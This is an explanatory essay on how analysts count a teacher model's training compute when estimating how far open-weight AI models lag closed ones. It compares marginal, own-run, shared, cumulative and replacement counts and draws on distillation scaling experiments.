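# Counting a teacher model's compute when measuring how far open AI models lag

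## Compute-based lags and why distilled models disturb them

Some developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) on their own servers and sell access. These models are called closed. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the parameters for anyone to download, which makes their models open-weight. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and governments care how long the delay is because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. TIME reported in 2024 that researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, described the delay as a window for studying new abilities before they spread.

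Analysts measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in two main ways. A capability-based lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of test performance and an open-weight model reaching it. A compute-based lag is the same interval for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a useful measure because analysts can often estimate it from a few published facts, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

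Distillation, a common technique, complicates compute-based measures of lag. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up abilities that its own training compute does not reflect, so anyone estimating the lag has to decide whether to count some of the teacher's compute in the student's total.

### Estimating training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model trains by reading text in small pieces called tokens, predicting each next token, and adjusting its parameters to make the prediction better. The prediction costs about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Working out the adjustment costs about twice as much again. That gives six FLOP per parameter per token, and hence the usual rule:

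training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. N counts only active parameters because many recent models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, checks the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The model was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A longer calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 6% more.

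The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an illustrative 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and take about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

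The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models with enough published detail to apply both, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work suggesting that the difference is usually no more than about a factor of two.

By convention, these figures cover only the final training run and leave out experiments and abandoned attempts. The omission can be large. Epoch AI thinks it likely that OpenAI used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Both methods also leave out the teacher's compute. Hardware logs cover the developer's own chips, and Erben and colleagues note that such logs cannot capture work done on inaccessible hardware, such as the hardware running a closed model behind a commercial interface. The 6 × N × D rule counts text from a teacher as part of D, so each token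 adds six FLOP per parameter whether it was written by a strong model or copied from a web page.

### From a compute ratio to months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model trained with more compute than that. If no other open-weight model reached GPT-4's level sooner, the compute-based lag at that level was 16 months.

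Usually the dates do not line up so conveniently. An analyst knows the compute of an open-weight model and the compute of the largest closed models at the time, and wants to turn the ratio between them into months. For that the analyst needs the growth rate of compute at the frontier, meaning among the largest training runs of the day. If frontier compute grows g-fold a year, then in t months it grows by a factor of g^(t/12). Setting that factor equal to the ratio r and solving for t gives

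lag in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The remaining question is what g to use. With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended a figure of 4 to 5. Its estimate for the ten largest runs at each date was 4.2-fold a year after 2018, and for the ten largest language models about 5-fold a year after mid-2020, the latter with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 7.3. At g = 4.5, a tenfold ratio is about 18 months.

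The rate has held up since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to a lag of 17 months, or about 15 to 20 months across the interval.

| Compute ratio | Months at g = 4 | Months at g = 5 | Months at g = 6 |
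|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 |

As the top row shows, two sound methods can give estimates of the same model's compute that differ by a factor of two, which alone changes the estimated lag by about five months.

A bigger difficulty is that frontier compute does not grow smoothly. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that GPT-5, released four weeks later, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. That is a more than sevenfold difference, or 15 months of growth, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Epoch AI's overall ranking. The choice of which closed model represents the frontier can therefore change a compute-based lag by more than a year, even before accounting for distillation.

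### How far behind open models are in ability

Capability-based lags are much shorter. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) on an index that combines many tests. The lag rose to six months when an open-weight model counted as caught up only if its central score was strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI suspects that even this understates the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models.

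Later estimates are similar. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that open-weight models took 4.8 and 6 months to pass two leading closed models from late 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity alone.

The two measures can give very different lags for the same pair of models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained the open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. By the formula, that ratio equals 18 months of frontier growth. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148.2 on the index to GPT-5's 150.0, well within each other's margins of error. Ordinary progress surely explains some of the discrepancy, since better algorithms and data let later models do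 more with the same compute. Error in the GPT-5 figure may explain some of it too. The compute estimates cannot show whether a teacher model accounts for part of the rest.

### Three forms of distillation

The original form works on probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically 100,000 or more of them. The developer runs teacher and student over the same text and adjusts the student until its whole distribution resembles the teacher's. In symbols, training minimises

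−Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

summed over all tokens x in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. This carries a lot of information per token. If the teacher gives 60% to one word and 30% to another, the student learns that both were reasonable, which a single sample of text cannot convey.

A developer can also train the student on text the teacher generates, without using its probabilities. The teacher writes answers to a set of questions, and the student learns to predict each token of them, as it would with any other text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that calling this distillation is, strictly speaking, a misuse of the older term, but the usage has stuck. The method needs little text compared with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens. The essay estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens,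 or some 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, to distil its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller ones.

In on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher writes the answer. The teacher scores it token by token, giving the probability that it would have assigned to each one, and training pushes the student towards tokens that the teacher rates as likely. This corrects the student's own mistakes. Text written by a strong teacher seldom contains the mistakes a weaker model makes, so a student trained only on such text gets little practice in recovering from them. The teacher has to run throughout training, because the student's answers change as it improves.

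With an open-weight teacher, a developer can do all three, but an outsider who pays for access to a closed model has fewer options. The outsider can always get generated text, although several developers hide or summarise the reasoning their models write before answering, which is often the most useful part to train on. Some interfaces have also returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which permits a partial version of the original method. Strict on-policy distillation needs an interface that accepts a text and returns the model's probability for every token in it, and commercial interfaces to closed models do not generally offer that. An outsider can approximate it by sending the student's answers to the closed model and asking for a grade or a correction.

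Some forms of distillation are impractical for outsiders. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models by "codistillation", in which a smaller model learns from a much larger one while both are being trained. Epoch AI notes that the smaller model is then trained on as much data as the larger one, which makes the method hard to copy through a commercial API.

### A small model with a large model's score

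Suppose a company trains a teacher with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, this takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second company's student will start from a base model with 10 billion active parameters, pretrained on the same number of tokens. Pretraining the base model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth as much.

The second company now buys 4 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. Generating them takes about two FLOP per teacher parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the student on them takes another 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Together, the two steps take roughly 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.2% of what the second company had already used for pretraining.

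Suppose the student then scores as well as models that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a teacher. An analyst who applies the standard rule records 6 × 10²³ FLOP for it and credits the second company with a fivefold gain in efficiency, equal to a year of frontier growth at the current rate. Another analyst adds the teacher's compute, records 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and concludes that the model took more than twice the usual compute for its score. At the same growth rate, the two entries for this model are 18 months apart.

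Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. The low entry is roughly right as a measure of how much compute the second company had to use, given that the teacher already existed and was for sale. It is badly wrong as a measure of how much compute all companies together had to use before a model this good could appear, or of what the second company could do if it lost access to the teacher. Other totals are also defensible, such as one that includes a share of the teacher's compute, or the amount the student would have needed on its own.

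Leaving out the teacher's compute also makes open-weight developers look further behind on a chart of training compute over time than their models' abilities warrant. In a study of efficiency, it makes them look better than they should, because part of the gain came from compute that another company paid for. A forecaster who relies on the long compute-based lag will expect strong open-weight models too late, while one who projects the apparent efficiency forward may expect open developers to overtake the frontier through distillation, which cannot take them past it. Epoch AI points out that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up.

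The same essay estimates that Chinese and open-model companies have very roughly a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, and it makes a weak guess that distillation narrows that gap several times without closing it. If "several" means three to five, the teacher's compute accounts for 8 to 12 of the 17 months that a tenfold ratio represents. The essay acknowledges that this guess rests on patchy evidence, but even 8 months is longer than the whole capability-based lag.

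Most sources of efficiency, such as a better algorithm, help every developer once they are published, and if both sides adopt one, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the side that lacks such a model for as long as the stronger side keeps selling access. Frontier companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, and the part of the apparent efficiency that came from the teacher would then stop growing.

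Closed developers also distil, usually from their own larger models. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as students of the full-sized ones, so their training compute similarly understates the compute used to create them. Counting teacher compute only for open models would replace one distortion in the comparison with another.

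## Five ways to count the compute behind a student

Up to four pieces of computation lie behind a distilled model. Each letter stands for the FLOP that piece took.

- B: pretraining the base model whose weights the student starts from
- T: training the teacher
- G: running the teacher to produce the text or probabilities that the student learns from
- S: training the student on that material

Erben and colleagues list T, G and S as the compute behind any training text written by a model. Human-written text involves only S, so its compute is much simpler to count.

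G is hard to estimate because developers throw away much of what a teacher writes. In the earlier example, the teacher used 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 4 billion tokens. If the developer asked for ten answers to every question and kept the best, the true figure is 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If it kept the best of a hundred, the figure is 8 × 10²² FLOP. The finished dataset is the same size in all three cases. Erben and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent amount of compute per training example.

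G can also exceed S. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) reports the metered electricity use of each stage of distillation. A 32-billion-parameter teacher used 10.6 kWh to write one set of training answers. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on those answers took 5.35 kWh, and training a 13-billion-parameter student took 28.65 kWh. For most students of large models, though, G and S are both small compared with B and T.

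### The counts as formulas

- Marginal count = S
- Own-run count = B + S
- Cumulative count = B + S + T + G
- Shared count = B + S + f × (T + G), where f is the fraction of the teacher's compute that the analyst assigns to this student
- Replacement count = C′, the compute that would have trained an equally good model without a teacher

The definition above counts G as part of the teacher's compute, so the marginal and own-run counts cover only work on the student's own weights. When the teacher generated its answers specifically for this student, one could reasonably add G to the marginal count.

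The own-run count, which leaves out the teacher's compute, is the usual baseline. Analysts can estimate it from facts about one model, and it doesn't change after release. It also treats open and closed models alike, since the published estimates for closed models leave out their teachers too. Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 is an own-run count. It covers the base model's pretraining and the later reasoning training, which Erben and colleagues put at about 20% of the total.

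The marginal count makes a poor baseline because most of what a student can do comes from its base model. For example, Microsoft built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, in 2023 by training an existing model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that this further training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 1% of the compute behind GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, yet Orca roughly matched the much later ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. An analyst who used the marginal count would have to conclude that Microsoft had trained a better model than GPT-3 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

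### One teacher and ten students

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten other developers each pretrain a base model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then train it further on the same set of the teacher's answers. Generating the answers takes 10²¹ FLOP, and each developer's further training takes another 10²¹. Each student ends up as good as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no teacher.

| Count | One student (FLOP) | Months of frontier growth above or below own-run | Sum over ten students (FLOP) |
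|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10²¹ | −52 | 10²² |
| Own-run | 10²⁴ | 0 | 10²⁵ |
| Shared, f = 1/10 | 2 × 10²⁴ | +5 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Replacement | 5 × 10²⁴ | +12 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | +18 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The lags in months assume that frontier compute grows fivefold a year. Excluding the marginal count, the choice of counting method changes this one student's estimated lag by up to 18 months.

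### Double counting

The eleven companies used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, 10²⁵ for the teacher and 10²⁵ for the ten base models. The ten cumulative counts add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶, more than five times as much, because each one includes the whole teacher. Only the shared counts add up to the actual total.

Each cumulative count is still correct for its own student. The error arises only when someone adds or averages these counts, for example to estimate how much compute lies behind a country's open models. The same problem occurs in energy accounting. *System Energy Assessment (SEA), Defining a Standard Measure of EROI* (2011), a paper on measuring businesses' energy use, notes that adding all the fuel the world buys to the average fuel use behind everything else it buys gives exactly twice the true total.

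Own-run counts can also include the same compute more than once. If the ten developers had all downloaded the same base model, their own-run counts would still sum to 10²⁵, even though only one company had pretrained a model.

### Regress

Teachers have their own teachers, so a full cumulative count has to go back more than one step. The earlier teachers often make little difference to the total. Suppose each teacher learned from a model one year older that took a fifth of the compute. If the student's immediate teacher took T, the whole chain took T × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …), or 1.25 × T. The earlier teachers add 25%, well within the factor of two by which two sound estimates of the same model's compute can differ.

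The chain can also lead to larger models. A developer who trains on the outputs of a "mini" model is using a teacher that probably learned from a full-sized one, which may have taken several times as much compute. Some datasets draw on many models. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a public set of graded answers built using 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

The problem is worse for web text, because any base model pretrained on pages collected since 2023 has probably trained on some text by GPT-4. If a single such page adds all of GPT-4's compute to the count, then every recent model probably has a cumulative count above 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including models that one person could train on a few rented chips. The count would no longer separate large efforts from small ones. Tracing the text would be hard, since Erben and colleagues note how difficult it is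 to audit a dataset for model-written text, let alone identify which model wrote it.

Two models can also teach each other. If A's total includes B's and B's total includes A's, then

a = (A's own run) + b and b = (B's own run) + a

and no finite numbers satisfy both equations. DeepSeek came close to this situation: its V3 learned from R1, according to Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, and it had built R1 on V3's base model. An analyst can get out of the loop by splitting the models into dated versions and adding each training run once. That requires the developer to have published which version learned from which.

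### Non-proportionality

Even if we knew exactly which models taught which, a teacher's compute wouldn't determine how much a student gains from that teacher. The cumulative count adds the same T whether the student learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers or a billion.

A teacher's quality may not increase with T either. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the estimated compute. A small student of Grok 4 would therefore have a cumulative count 15 months above that of an identical student of GPT-5, entirely because of how efficiently two other companies used compute to train their models.

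Erben and colleagues doubt that measurement can fix this. They find it exceptionally difficult to work out how a helper model's training compute affects the quality of the data it produces. Even if an experiment showed how much the data had improved the student, they know of no reliable way to convert that improvement into a share of the helper's FLOP. A similar difficulty arises when developers combine several existing models into one mixture-of-experts model. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would sum to 10²⁶, but the combined model may not be as capable as one trained with that much, so Erben and colleagues count only the largest by default.

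### Lessons from accounting

Accountants have long had to divide costs that several products share. A farmer who sells both wool and mutton buys feed for the whole flock, and no one can measure how much of it goes into the wool. The accountant picks a key, such as weight or sales value, and divides the bill in proportion to it. The parts add up to the whole with any key, so accountants choose one by convention and by the purpose of the accounts.

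*Product Costing in Data Pipelines* (2026) studies a problem closer to distillation. In systems like Alibaba's, thousands of streams of processed data feed into one another and into final products. Dependency cycles, like the one between V3 and R1, are pervasive in these systems. Unlike steel, which can go into only one car, a table of data can feed any number of products. A teacher is like a shared table, because using its outputs for one student leaves them available for the next.

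The fraction f in the shared count depends on how we divide the teacher's compute. The table above divides it equally among ten students, which gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each. But the company probably trained the teacher mainly to serve paying customers, so we could instead divide its compute by the tokens it writes. Suppose it writes 10¹⁴ tokens in total, and a student learns from 4 billion of them. That student's share is then 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is negligible compared with the compute used to train its base model.

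Converting the price of the teacher's tokens into compute gives a figure in between. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens cost $40,000. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million, so $40,000 would buy about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the student's pretraining. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar approach for developers who buy answers from a closed model and can't know the compute behind them. The developer would estimate it from context and the market value of compute, much as accountants estimate the "fair value" of an asset that has no exact price.

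Shared counts also change after the fact. The first student has to carry the whole teacher until a second one appears, and an eleventh student lowers the count of the other ten. Lambert and Luccioni show how strongly this affects the apparent cost of distillation. They divide the electricity for generating the teacher's answers by the number of students, N, that use them, and derive the N at which distillation breaks even with ordinary training on existing answers:

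N = (energy to generate the teacher's answers) ÷ (energy saved in training each student)

For a student with 7 billion parameters, ordinary training took 18.45 kWh and training on the teacher's answers took 16.6 kWh. At a saving of 1.85 kWh per student, it takes about six students to offset the teacher's 10.6 kWh. This comparison slightly favors distillation because the distilled students were worse, averaging 79% of the teacher's scores against 90% for the ordinary ones. It also counts only G, and including T would make the break-even number far higher.

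Life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal, has two established approaches. An attributional assessment divides existing burdens among products. A consequential assessment estimates how the total burden would change if someone made more or less of a product. The shared count is attributional. The marginal count is roughly consequential, since it covers what one more student adds once the teacher exists, though a strict version would include G. The replacement count is also consequential, but it estimates the effect of removing the teacher.

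The distinction is useful here, but assessing products and estimating a lag have different purposes. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever product it is assigned to, so people who assess products have good reason to want shares that add up. Someone estimating a lag uses compute as a stand-in for ability. The ten students' shared counts add up, but each would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the student had learned a great deal from the teacher or almost nothing.

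### The replacement count

The replacement count avoids this problem by starting from what the student can do. It comes from an idea that Davidson and colleagues called the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare methods of improving a model after its main training, such as letting it use a web browser or training it on a teacher's explanations. Since each method helped on different tests, they converted every improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it:

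1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the new performance.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that would reach the new performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improvement is a teacher, C′ is the replacement count. Hilton and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the idea, also in 2023, describing a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least training compute needed to match it.

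Davidson and colleagues used Orca as their example of a student that learned from teacher models. Its base model took about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train, and learning from the teachers added about 2.5%. Orca performed roughly as well as ChatGPT, whose training compute OpenAI had not published. Davidson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT took between 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as GPT-3, and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's compute. That is 4 to 24 times Orca's compute, and they used the geometric midpoint, about 10 times.

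Orca's own-run count is therefore about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and its replacement count is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its cumulative count is above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP because GPT-4 was one of its teachers. At the current growth rate, frontier training compute would take 17 months to grow from the own-run count to the replacement count, or 10 to 24 months given the uncertainty about ChatGPT. It would take more than 40 months to grow from the own-run count to the cumulative count.

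Davidson and colleagues did no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Orca and ChatGPT had different architectures and training data, so some of the tenfold gain may not have come from the teachers. The gain also depends heavily on the test. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, gained more than 20-fold in mathematics and nothing in translation. On a test where more compute barely helps, almost any improvement counts as a very large gain. The gain can vary with model size too, so a figure from a small student may not hold for a large one.

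They also stressed that a student needs a better model to learn from, so teachers can distort compute counts much more for models behind the frontier than for models at the frontier.

Step 3 has become harder because it needs models that had no teacher, and most recent models have trained on at least some model-written text. A replacement count based on recent models is too low because it measures the student's advantage over typical models of its day, which also had some help.

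### Where teachers enter a lag estimate

Some compute-based lags, such as the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, depend only on the largest training runs. Small students don't affect these lags because they are never among the largest runs. Counting teachers' compute changes the lag only if the developers of the largest open models trained them on a stronger model's outputs. If an open model with an own-run count of 10²⁵ FLOP learned from a closed model that took 10²⁶, switching to the cumulative count shortens the lag by 18 months.

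The analyst has to identify the largest runs by own-run count before considering whether to add anything for teachers. A student's cumulative count is always larger than its teacher's compute, T. If the analyst ranked open models by cumulative count, any open student of GPT-4, however small, would pass GPT-4's compute on the day the student was released. The measured lag would shrink to the time it takes to collect some of GPT-4's answers and train on them.

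Other estimates match models by ability first and then compare their compute or price, so any distilled model can shift them. Suppose an analyst tracks the least compute that any open model has needed to reach a given score. When one of the ten students above appears, that minimum drops from 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP, even though nobody has found a better way to train a model from scratch.

Prices probably behave in a similar way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) groups models by their score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and tracks the price of the cheapest model in each group over time. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The paper gives mixture-of-experts designs and greater use of distillation as possible reasons for the faster fall at the top, but it doesn't separate their effects.

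The replacement count also depends on the tests used to match the student to closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A student will therefore tend to get a higher count when matched on public tests than on private ones. Leaked test questions could explain some of the difference, and so could distillation. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more likely to do well on a few chosen benchmarks and worse in general.

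A lag measured only by capability needs no rule for counting a teacher's compute, because the measure doesn't use compute. Distillation still shortens this lag by helping open developers reach a given score sooner. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between open and frontier models has grown while the lag in ability has stayed roughly constant. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a few very large, inefficient closed training runs. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

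### Which count for which question

| Question | Count |
|---|---|
| How much compute does one more student take, once the base model and teacher exist? | Marginal, plus G |
| How large a model has the developer trained itself? | Own-run |
| How much compute would it need to match the student with no teacher? | Replacement |
| How much compute did the first model of this kind depend on? | Cumulative |
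| How much compute did a whole group of models take? | Shared, added up |

The table omits what the developer spent because that depends on which steps the developer did itself. For a company that downloaded its base model and bought the teacher's answers, it is the marginal count plus the price of the answers. If the company also pretrained the base model, it is the own-run count plus that price. A company that also trained the teacher spent the cumulative count, although it may fairly spread T over its other products. Casper and colleagues complain that DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, under $6 million, left out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek had also paid for.

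Judging what a developer could do alone takes two counts. Each of the ten developers has shown that it can carry out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its student performs like a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher's owner cut off access, a developer starting afresh with the same compute could expect a model with the ability typical of 10²⁴ FLOP, one year of frontier growth behind its student. The developer might not lose ability immediately, because it would still have the teacher's answers it had already collected. Erben and colleagues point out that such data stays useful and can be used to train entirely different models later.

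## Experiments on how much compute a teacher saves

The cleanest way to find a replacement count is to train the same model with and without a teacher and compare the results. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran a large set of these experiments, training teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens.

All the models trained on C4, a public collection of English web text, and each student trained on a different part of it than its teacher did. The students started from random parameters and learned only from the teacher's probabilities. There was no base model, so B is zero and S covers the student's entire pretraining.

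They measured quality by loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.4 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 9%.

For ordinary training, the loss follows a formula of a familiar kind:

loss = E + (a / N^α + b / D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks as the model gets more parameters (N) or more training tokens (D). The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. For a student, Busbridge and colleagues found a similar formula:

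student's loss = L_T + g × (a′ / N_S^α′ + b′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student would have achieved without it. Both formulas matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

The teacher's size and training data don't appear separately in the student's formula. A large teacher with little training and a small teacher with a lot of training were interchangeable if they had the same loss, so the teacher's compute affects the student only through the teacher's quality.

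### The compute formula

Busbridge and colleagues estimate the compute behind a distilled model as

compute ≈ 3 × F(N_S) × D_S + u × F(N_T) × D_S + v × 3 × F(N_T) × D_T

F(N) is roughly 2N, the compute a model with N parameters uses to predict one token. N_T is the teacher's number of parameters, and D_T is the number of tokens it trained on.

- The first term is the student's training, S. With F(N) = 2N, it is the usual 6 × N × D.
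- The second is the teacher's scoring, G. The teacher has to process every token that the student trains on and give its probabilities for the next one.
- The third is the teacher's own training, T.

The switches u and v are each 1 if the analyst counts its term and 0 otherwise. For small models that read long texts, 2N is too low, so the experiments used a corrected version of F.

Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 500 billion tokens, and its teacher has 8 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion. Using F(N) = 2N:

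| Scenario | u | v | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free teacher: it exists, and someone has stored its probabilities | 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Scoring paid: the teacher exists but still has to score the text | 1 | 0 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Training paid: a new teacher, with stored probabilities that many students reuse | 0 | 1 | 2.2 × 10²² |
| Both paid: a new teacher for a single student | 1 | 1 | 3.0 × 10²² |

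The scenario that leaves out the teacher's compute gives the own-run count, and the scenario that counts both kinds of teacher compute gives the cumulative count. The two counts differ tenfold here, which equals 17 months of growth in frontier compute. The formula also allows fractions for u and v, which would give a shared count, but Busbridge and colleagues worked through only the values 0 and 1.

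In this example, scoring took more compute than training the student. By the formula, this is true whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Training on a few billion tokens of written answers avoids most of this compute, which is why G was so small for the students in earlier examples.

### Savings with and without a free teacher

When none of the teacher's compute is counted, or only the compute for scoring, distillation outperforms ordinary training at modest compute budgets. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows and disappears above some level. That level is higher for larger students, because they need more data to get close to their performance limit and a good teacher helps them get there faster.

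The advantage disappears because a teacher changes how a student learns but not what its parameters can express. Given unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model of a given size. Distillation does equally well only if the teacher is exactly right for the student. With any other teacher, the student stays worse no matter how much data it gets.

Busbridge and colleagues used their formulas to predict that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training. For a student with 10 billion parameters and a loss of 2.2, distillation takes about half. The paper gives these figures for the scenario that counts the compute for both training and running the teacher. But it also states that ordinary training always does better in that scenario, so the figures probably leave out the teacher's training.

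One student needed about two thirds as many tokens as ordinary training would, and the other needed about half. A student's own compute is proportional to its tokens, so the replacement count is 1.5 to 2 times the own-run count, a difference equal to three to five months of frontier growth. This gain is much smaller than the tenfold gain estimated for Orca or the several-fold narrowing of the compute gap that Epoch AI guesses distillation produces.

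Even 1.5 to 2 may be too high, because the ordinary model in these comparisons had to be the same size as the student. A developer who could choose any size might reach the same loss with less compute. The saving also depends on the target loss. Distillation takes more compute than ordinary training when the target is close to the best loss a student can reach, even if the teacher's compute is not counted.

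The result reverses when the teacher's training compute is counted. For the same total compute, ordinary training gave a lower loss than training a teacher and then distilling it into one student, except at very large budgets, where the losses were about equal. Busbridge and colleagues are slightly more cautious in the abstract of the published version, where they write that ordinary training is "generally preferable" in this case. They point out that this result is to be expected, since otherwise training a teacher first would beat training directly on the data.

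If a teacher plus one student never beats ordinary training with the same total compute, the replacement count can't be larger than the cumulative count. This might not hold for a closed teacher that learned from data the student's developer could never get, since ordinary training on the developer's own data might not match the student, however much compute it used.

They also worked out how a developer should divide a budget that covers both models. For a student of 10 billion parameters or more and a budget of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the best split is about a third each for training the student, training the teacher, and scoring. Counting only the student's own training run would then capture about a third of the compute, a difference of eight months in the measured lag. For a student under 3 billion parameters and a budget below 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go to training the teacher.

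A later experiment at Google DeepMind found small gains from a teacher whose own compute was not counted. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained students of 123 million and 735 million parameters with and without a teacher of 3.4 billion, and gave both versions of each student the same compute. The teacher lowered the smaller student's best loss from 3.063 to 3.005 and the larger student's from 2.639 to 2.609. The teacher's own loss was 2.397, so distillation closed roughly a tenth of the gap between student and teacher. The distilled students' error rates on five language tests were also 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

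Choosing the training settings mattered about as much as having a teacher. About half of the smaller student's distilled runs did not reach a lower loss than ordinary training with the same settings.

"Equal compute" in this study means that the models' own training runs used equal compute. Guigon and colleagues treated the compute for the teacher's scoring as negligible because they had stored its probabilities in advance. By the 6 × N × D rule, the longest run of the larger student took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The teacher's scoring of the text for that run took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training the teacher took about 2.2 × 10²¹. The student's own run was therefore less than a fifth of the total compute used to produce it.

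### The capacity gap

In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher first lowered the student's loss and then raised it, even though the student's size and data stayed fixed. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

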